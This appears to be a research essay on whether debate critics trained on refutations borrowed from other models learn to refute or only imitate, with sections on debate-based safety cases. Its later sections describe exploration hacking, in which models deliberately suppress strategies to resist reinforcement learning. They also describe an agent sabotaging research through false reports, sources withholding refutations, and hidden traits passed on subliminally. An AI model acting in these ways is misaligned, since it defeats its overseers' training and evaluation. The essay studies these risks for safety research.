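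*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports that training an agent to predict an expert model's critiques of the agent's own mistakes worked better than training it on the expert's corrected actions alone. The average gain was 5.0%, though it varied considerably between settings. The paper measured success at tasks such as simulated online shopping, so the result supports using critiques for training but doesn't show that the agent became a better critic.

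In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a model that received only critique training during reinforcement learning became significantly better at solving problems, although training directly on problem-solving worked far better. The improvement would be hard to explain if the model had learned only the usual wording of a critique. It had first learned from example critiques, but the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own.

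### Does imitation prevent transfer?

Changing c from 41 to 17 changes a detail of the task but not the method. Chu, Zhai and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025; SFT is supervised fine-tuning). In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time.

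| Test with the changed rule | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

On this evidence, a critic that imitates borrowed refutations would answer n = 40 to every polynomial, while one that learns from rewards would adapt its answer. But Chu and colleagues found that the model needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to stabilise its output format, so their results also support imitation as a first stage.

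Later work attributes the failure more to the training examples than to the method. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traces much of it to using the same instructions in every example, which lets a model learn to answer without reading them. When Lin varied the instructions and included step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on his benchmarks, including on harder puzzles. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons of training methods often also varied the quality of the data, the amount of training and the strength of the starting model.

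The amount and origin of the data matter too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same total budget of sampled solutions. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when its solutions also came from a carefully chosen mix of sources. Training on this mix also worked substantially better than training on a larger model's solutions alone, which is a reason to combine the critic's own rare successes with refutations from more than one source.

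Imitating a format can still look like learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which training on only ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. The model can hardly have learned correct reasoning from those examples, so it probably learned to lay out its answers in a way that drew on skills it already had.

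The replies make it hard to argue that imitation must produce a memoriser, but they don't show that it will produce a good critic. Transfer is also uncertain in mixed groups, where LUFFY beat on-policy training by only half a point on benchmarks outside mathematics. A trainer could follow Lin by using many constants and explaining why n = c − 1 works. Training only on the borrowed sentence "n = 40 gives 1681" for one claim would recreate the conditions in which Chu and colleagues saw memorisation.

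### New refutations or more frequent old ones

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since it may only make a model repeat its existing successes more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. A verifiable reward can come from, for example, a program that checks the final answer.

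The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, the model's success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on its training problems, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

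Lucky guesses could inflate scores over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. The original model answered 25 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but checked this on only two competition problems.

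By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This is one of the best reasons to hope that borrowed refutations can extend what a critic finds, and it agrees with Huang and colleagues' results for Prefix-RFT. However, Yue and colleagues compared finished models with different training data, so they didn't test how many borrowed solutions a model needs or whether one per rollout group would be enough.

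*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) presents evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Some problems that the original model had failed in all of 256 attempts became solvable during training, but some previously solvable problems became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of the gains could be chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in another 256 without any training. The paper's stronger evidence is a separate run that updated the model only on a group of very hard problems, which raised its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's.

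*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the original model rarely solves. Training can settle on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one. A refutation written by another model could keep a critic from settling on quibbles in this way. The paper's own remedy protects successes the model already had, and the paper doesn't claim that this remedy replaces distillation.

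Part of the dispute depends on what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models learn to solve problems they previously couldn't by getting better at the individual steps. In the earlier example of a four-step refutation, raising the critic's chance at each step from 0.1 to 0.5 would make it succeed once in 16 attempts instead of once in 10,000. The critic could already do each step some of the time, but the complete refutation would be new to anyone using it.

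*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is more sceptical. It finds that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes an emerging middle position that reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviours a model already has, but may produce new ones near the limit of its competence. If this is right, refutations borrowed from other models would matter most for claims beyond that limit, where the critic's own samples contain no good refutation to select.

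### Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning

A critic may also learn to refute by confronting its own conflicting answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models this way in *Learning from Self-Debate*, using a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). The training prepares models for cooperative debate, in which several models read one another's solutions, revise their own and then vote.

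1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. The program picks two of them. In the better version, these give the most common and second most common answers.
3. The model sees one as its own earlier solution and the other as another agent's. The prompt asks it to criticise the points of conflict and give a final answer.
4. A checker gives +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, in both rounds, and the program trains the model on all of them.

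No weak judge decides the reward, and the learner writes all the arguments itself. The method therefore tests whether training on disagreements produces a skill that transfers, but it does not test training on refutations written by other models.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a model of belief. An agent starts with weight a spread over the possible answers and gives the right one a share p. It then adds weight s from the other agents' answers and weight m from its own criticism of them. If the others are right as often as the agent expects, their answers alone leave p unchanged on average. With criticism, the expected change is

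(b − m · p) / (a + m + s)

where b is the weight that the criticism is expected to give the right answer. Suppose a = 10, m = 5, s = 5 and p = 0.4. If criticism gives the right answer 3 of its 5 units, p rises by (3 − 2) / 20, to 0.45. If it gives only 2, it merely repeats the agent's existing belief and p stays at 0.4.

In the experiments, five copies of a model answered each problem, exchanged solutions once and voted. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four mathematics benchmarks. The comparison models received ordinary training with DAPO.

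| Model and training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, SDRL | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SDRL | 56.7 | 61.6 |

SDRL uses extra computation, but a shorter run of the smaller model, which used fewer resources than the DAPO run, still reached 55.8% accuracy after debate. The skill also carried over to mixed debates, in which three SDRL models and two DAPO models from the same family reached 56.9% accuracy.

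The training transferred less well beyond mathematics. On four sets of questions about common sense, human preferences and medicine, the SDRL model scored 73.8% after debate, compared with 70.7% for the DAPO model. More than half of this gain was present before the debate began. Debating raised the SDRL model's accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered the DAPO model's by 1.2. In summarising news articles, both models' scores fell after debating.

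Liu and colleagues also had a judge model score the critiques on whether they found the real conflict, whether the criticism was correct and specific, and whether the agent made a sensible decision to keep or revise its answer. After training, the average score rose from 3.17 to 3.74 out of 9. The judge could have been rewarding style, but the agents also changed wrong answers to right ones more often on all four mathematics benchmarks, and changed right ones to wrong ones less often on three. These results are better evidence that the agents learned to criticise, although even the trained model's critiques scored less than half of the available points.

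### An experiment that would separate the two

A controlled experiment could show whether a debate critic learns from other models' refutations or only copies them. It would compare five versions of the critic, each trained on the same fixed proposals with the same number of updates.

| Arm | What the critic trains on |
|---|---|
| Own critiques | Eight critiques of its own per group |
| Borrowed | Seven of its own and one sound refutation from a stronger model |
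| Plain borrowed | The same, with the refutation rewritten in the critic's usual style |
| Style only | The same, with the refutation's evidence replaced by false evidence but its reward left unchanged |
| Fine-tuned first | The borrowed refutations by imitation, then eight critiques of its own per group |

A program should check the critic's evidence and set its rewards, so that a judge's mistakes don't affect the comparison. The exception is the style-only arm, which deliberately rewards the false evidence in the borrowed text to show how much the critic gains from the source's format and tone alone. The corrupted examples in the survey suggest that it might gain from these. Half of the refutations in the borrowed arms should give only the counterexample, and half should also explain how to find it. That would test whether explanations help critics transfer, as they helped Lin's models.

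The claims should cover perhaps 30 kinds of flaw, with ten of those kinds kept out of training. The experimenter would choose false claims that the critic refutes less than once in 1,000 attempts, and match each with a similar true one. The experimenter would then measure the starting success rates on fresh samples, because the samples used to pick hard claims make those claims look harder than they are.

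| Measure | Prediction if the critic imitates | Prediction if it learns to refute |
|---|---|---|
| Training claims | More refutations | More refutations |
| Same flaw, new numbers | Little change, with old numbers reappearing | More refutations |
| New kinds of flaw | No change | Some improvement |
| True counterparts | More false attacks | No more false attacks |
| Scripted rebuttals | Repeats itself or gives way | Supplies the missing step, or withdraws a bad objection |
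| A separate judge's verdict after paraphrase | Fewer wins | About as many wins |
| Refuted at least once in 1,000 attempts, new claims | No change | More claims |

If the critic trained on borrowed refutations beats the critics in the own-critiques and style-only arms on claims with new numbers, without attacking more true claims, it has learned a method. If it beats them only on the training claims, it has learned the answers to those claims. Similar gains in the borrowed and style-only arms would suggest that the gains come from format. If a critic improves on new numbers but not on new kinds of flaw, it has learned to refute one type of claim, and a trainer would need to borrow refutations for each type.

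Comparing the borrowed arm with the fine-tuned-first arm would show whether mixing refutations into the update is worth the trouble. Limozin and colleagues' results in mathematics suggest that fine-tuning first could work better, at least when the trainer has plenty of refutations.

The experimenter would need about 300 claims per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of new claims refuted, at the usual 5% significance level. Each arm also needs several training runs, because runs differ by chance. The experimenter could then repeat the first two arms with a weak judge setting the rewards, to measure how much of any real skill remains.

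## What borrowed refutations cannot supply

A critic that learns everything its source can teach will still miss the flaws that the source misses. This limits how much borrowed refutations can improve a critic, and how much a trainer can conclude when the source finds nothing to add.

### When no stronger model exists

A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to borrow refutations from, but a different model of similar strength or a small model trained for one field can still help. Huang and colleagues' mathematics results are mildly encouraging, since openings from a model of the learner's own size worked almost as well as those from a much larger one.

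The trainer can also get refutations from the learner itself by sampling more critiques. A critic that refutes the prime claim once in 10,000 critiques has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 30,000. The trainer can then add that critique to later rollout groups for the same proposal. Identifying it is hard, because a judge that accepts 5% of unsound critiques will accept about 1,500 of them alongside the three or so sound ones. If the refutation has a probability of one in a billion, no realistic amount of sampling will find it.

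Another possibility is to reward the critic for trying something new. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning needs deliberate exploration, but says it is unclear which existing techniques, if any, will scale to language models. A central difficulty is measuring novelty in text. For example, critiques that try n = 11, 12 and 13 are all new, but none refutes the prime claim.

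Tools can find some refutations without any insight. A program that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on reaches n = 40 on its 41st attempt. The same search could not feasibly refute the claim that n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 never share a factor greater than 1, which first fails at a 52-digit number. A computer algebra system can find that number using the resultant of the two polynomials, a fixed number that any shared factor must divide. But the source has to know which tool to use, and many claims in a debate can't be stated in a form a program can test.

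Some arguments contain flaws that no source model can find, so borrowed refutations can't expose them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. For example, a proposer could support a false claim with a hundred steps and put the mistake in one that depends on the factors of a thousand-digit number. In ordinary debate, a critic that can't point to the flaw loses. Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by switching to prover–estimator debate, the form that Guan and Hou tried to train, in which the estimator can express doubt about the argument without naming the false step.

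### Blind spots that models share

A source from another model family helps only if it misses different flaws than the debater does. There is some evidence on whether families miss the same flaws, but it concerns judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and learned through Direct Preference Optimization to favour those it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After training, the model accepted 94% of its test answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

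Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the trained model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of three training runs, and the last figure averages 65% across all three. Using the joint verdict as the training reward made the results worse. The three judges came to accept 73% of the wrong answers together, up from 41%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

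The table suggests that much of the shared blind spot Zhou attributes to self-play existed before training. If the three judges had made independent mistakes at the rates shown, they would all have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it. The actual figures were 44% and 55%, so the increase came mainly from each judge being fooled more often, and there is no sign that their mistakes became more alike. Either way, a trainer can't assume that a panel of judges from different families will catch a false critique.

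The experiment doesn't show that critics from three families would miss the same flaws. The judges only had to accept or reject an answer, and no opponent argued against it. Zhou limits the conclusion to judges used as a reward in this way and describes debate as a different mechanism.

The judges could have found most of these errors. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked without seeing a proposed answer. When prompted to recompute the answer it was judging, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of them. A critic could likewise solve the problem before reading the proposal, then look for a flaw if the two answers differed.

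Committing to an answer first requires a model that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, while one with eight billion improved. A critic that has not tried n = 40 might commit to the same wrong answer, that n² + n + 41 is always prime, and then find nothing to object to.

Additional critics would be less useful if they shared blind spots. Suppose three critics each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of flaws get past all three. On Zhou's programming tasks, three judges accepted the same wrong programs 2.4 times as often as independent judges would have. With that much overlap, about 6% of flaws would get past all three critics, and with identical blind spots, 30% would.

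### Errors and traits that come with the text

Filtering can remove borrowed refutations with visible errors, but a source model may pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a model in its prompt that it loved pandas, for example, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded badly formatted lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy then named pandas as its favourite animal more often than a copy trained on lists from a model without the prompt.

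The effect can be large. After fine-tuning on lists from a Qwen model prompted to favour Donald Trump, the copy named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Text filters are unlikely to catch this, since a simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. But the effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some Qwen copies became less likely to name the animal their source preferred.

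The original explanation depends on the source and the student starting with the same weights. A small change to those weights gives the source its trait, and when the student imitates the source's output on any subject, its own weights move partly in the same direction. If this were the whole explanation, a trainer could avoid the problem by borrowing refutations from a model with a different base.

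Later work makes that safeguard less certain. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models that differ in initial weights, training data, size or architecture. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which training data consisting of concise answers carried biases between model families. None of the defences tried in that experiment reliably detected the biases.

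*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA too. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* demonstrates transfer in a very small model, Pythia-160M, when all of its weights are trained, so LoRA doesn't seem to be necessary.

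A source model that shares the learner's base model is probably the best fit, but the evidence that hidden traits transfer is also strongest for such pairs. In debate training, the main worry would be a reluctance to attack certain kinds of claim. A source with this trait could still write only sound refutations, so a filter that checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

None of these experiments tested whether habits of criticism pass from one model to another in this way. They also trained the student entirely on the source's text. In a mixed group, one critique in eight is borrowed, and the borrowed one has less influence as the critic improves. The risk may therefore be smaller in debate, though nobody has measured it.

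Rewriting refutations in the critic's style may not remove a hidden trait, because Gisler, He and Qiu found that one such bias survived faithful paraphrasing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* studies traits that pass through a source's token probabilities for text the student wrote, so on-policy distillation may not prevent transfer either. A trainer could instead test for transferred traits by comparing critics trained with and without borrowed text. The comparison should cover many kinds of claim, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that students can pick up traits related to the source's, which a test for the source's own trait would miss.

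### Help for only one debater

The argument for honesty in debate depends on both players reaching equilibrium, but borrowed refutations directly improve only the critic. The debaters don't need equal resources, and in the prover–estimator game, Buhl and colleagues allow the estimator to use more computation than the prover, provided the difference grows only polynomially. But a proposer learns to be honest only if true claims win more often than false ones.

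The table shows three hypothetical critics, each facing equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Critic | True claims that win | False claims that win | Proposer's advantage from being right | Critic's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before borrowing | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 15% |
| Has learned sound refutations | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 35% |
| Has learned to win with any attack | 45% | 40% | 5 points | 57.5% |

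The last critic wins most often, but the proposer learns less about honesty from it than from the untrained critic. A trainer who tracks only the critic's win rate would wrongly see this as progress.

The proposer may also need help. For example, it should answer the earlier false critique that 23 divides 1601 by replying that the division leaves a remainder of 14. If it rarely produces such replies, a critic that has improved through borrowing will defeat true claims more often. The trainer could borrow defences of true claims and place them among the proposer's own rebuttals.

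When one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, some of the imbalance may correct itself. If the model learns as critic that the polynomial fails at n = 40, it may stop claiming as proposer that the polynomial is always prime. No published experiment appears to have tested supplying refutations to only one side, so the concern rests on the theory.

### What a winning refutation proves

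Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. In their scenario, a company uses an AI agent for its own research, and the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The safety argument requires this training to reach an approximate equilibrium. It isn't enough for rewards to level off, because the debaters may simply never have tried a better strategy.

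The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't explored. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get one. Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to do this, and the resulting models could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. They also found that frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when the models know enough about their training.

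Borrowed refutations provide a one-sided test. Let V(c) be the critic's average reward against the current proposer, V(s) the average reward when a source writes the critiques instead, and V* the highest average that any critic could earn. Because V* is at least as large as V(s),

V* − V(c) ≥ V(s) − V(c)

If the critic earns 0.30 and the source earns 0.42, the critic falls at least 0.12 short of the best possible strategy, apart from sampling error. A safety case that allows a shortfall of only 0.05 would then fail. If the source also earns 0.30, the formula gives only a lower bound of zero, which holds for any critic.

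Even a positive result needs interpretation. A winning refutation shows that the critic missed something, but if the refuted claim comes up once in 10,000 debates, finding the refutation adds at most 0.0001 to the average reward. A bluff that fools the judge also shows that the critic could have earned more, but training on it would make the critic less honest. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are worth much less when the reward is unreliable. If the source model is much larger than the critic, it may refute claims that the critic could not learn to refute with any amount of training. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating what further training should find by taking the best of many samples from a trusted model, which gives a lower bound.

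Conclusions are harder to draw when the source finds nothing. Suppose the critic misses a winning refutation for a share g of the proposals, and the source would find a share d of those missed refutations. The source then finds one for g × d of all proposals. If it finds none in a random sample of 300, the trainer can be 95% confident that g × d is below about 1%. The resulting bound on g depends on d.

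| Share of missed refutations that the source can find (d) | Upper limit on proposals with a missed refutation (g) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% or less | No useful limit |

A trainer can estimate d by planting known flaws in proposals and counting how many the source catches among those the critic misses. But somebody had to think of those flaws, so they may be easier to find than the ones that matter. Blind spots that the source shares with the critic make d smallest where the critic is weakest, and d would be smaller still if the source deliberately withheld refutations.

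In the online discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, co-author Marie_DB says that a lack of gains from further exploration would be "some evidence" that debaters aren't deliberately ignoring flaws. She adds that nobody knows yet whether any of the proposed methods will work. Another commenter argues that ordinary difficulties with exploration could be fatal even if no model withholds anything, because the number of possible debates grows exponentially. The commenter also expects further training always to improve the debaters, which would leave no clear sign of when they are good enough. Borrowed refutations can't provide that sign, although they can show that a critic isn't good enough yet.

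Buhl and colleagues also propose training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed. If its reward rises substantially, it had been missing a better strategy. In the prime example, the critic would probably still not find n = 40, for the same reason it didn't in the original training. Adding borrowed refutations to the extra training would make the test stronger. A matching test for the proposer would need borrowed proposals and defences, since an equilibrium requires both debaters to be near their best.

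### Whether trained debaters reach their best responses

In theory, a prover that makes false claims in prover–estimator debate will lose on average if the estimator plays a best response, the strategy that does best against that prover. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training can reach such strategies. Equilibria are quick to compute in related games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but a language model's strategies can't be listed.

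In Guan and Hou's experiment, neither the estimator nor the prover learned to play well. The estimator was trained to minimise (y − p)², where p is its probability for a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25. The estimator's penalty fluctuated but did not steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a trained three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's answers were all close to 0.5, although the prompt included the passage under discussion. The prover broke claims into smaller ones that had little to do with the original, which gave the estimator little to learn from.

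Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents converged on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements don't support this for the prover, which barely changed. They also call the failure structural, but list shallow debates and weak supervision among its likely causes. They didn't run a test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments. It shows that a developer can't assume agents will learn best responses just because the rewards follow the theory.

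A stronger model could have given the prover more coherent ways to break down a claim. That would have addressed only part of the failure, because the models that checked the final claims also gave noisy verdicts. Guan and Hou recommend making those verdicts reliable first, then collecting good decompositions and training the estimator on them before the two players train together. Until the verdicts are reliable, a sound borrowed decomposition might score no higher than an incoherent one.
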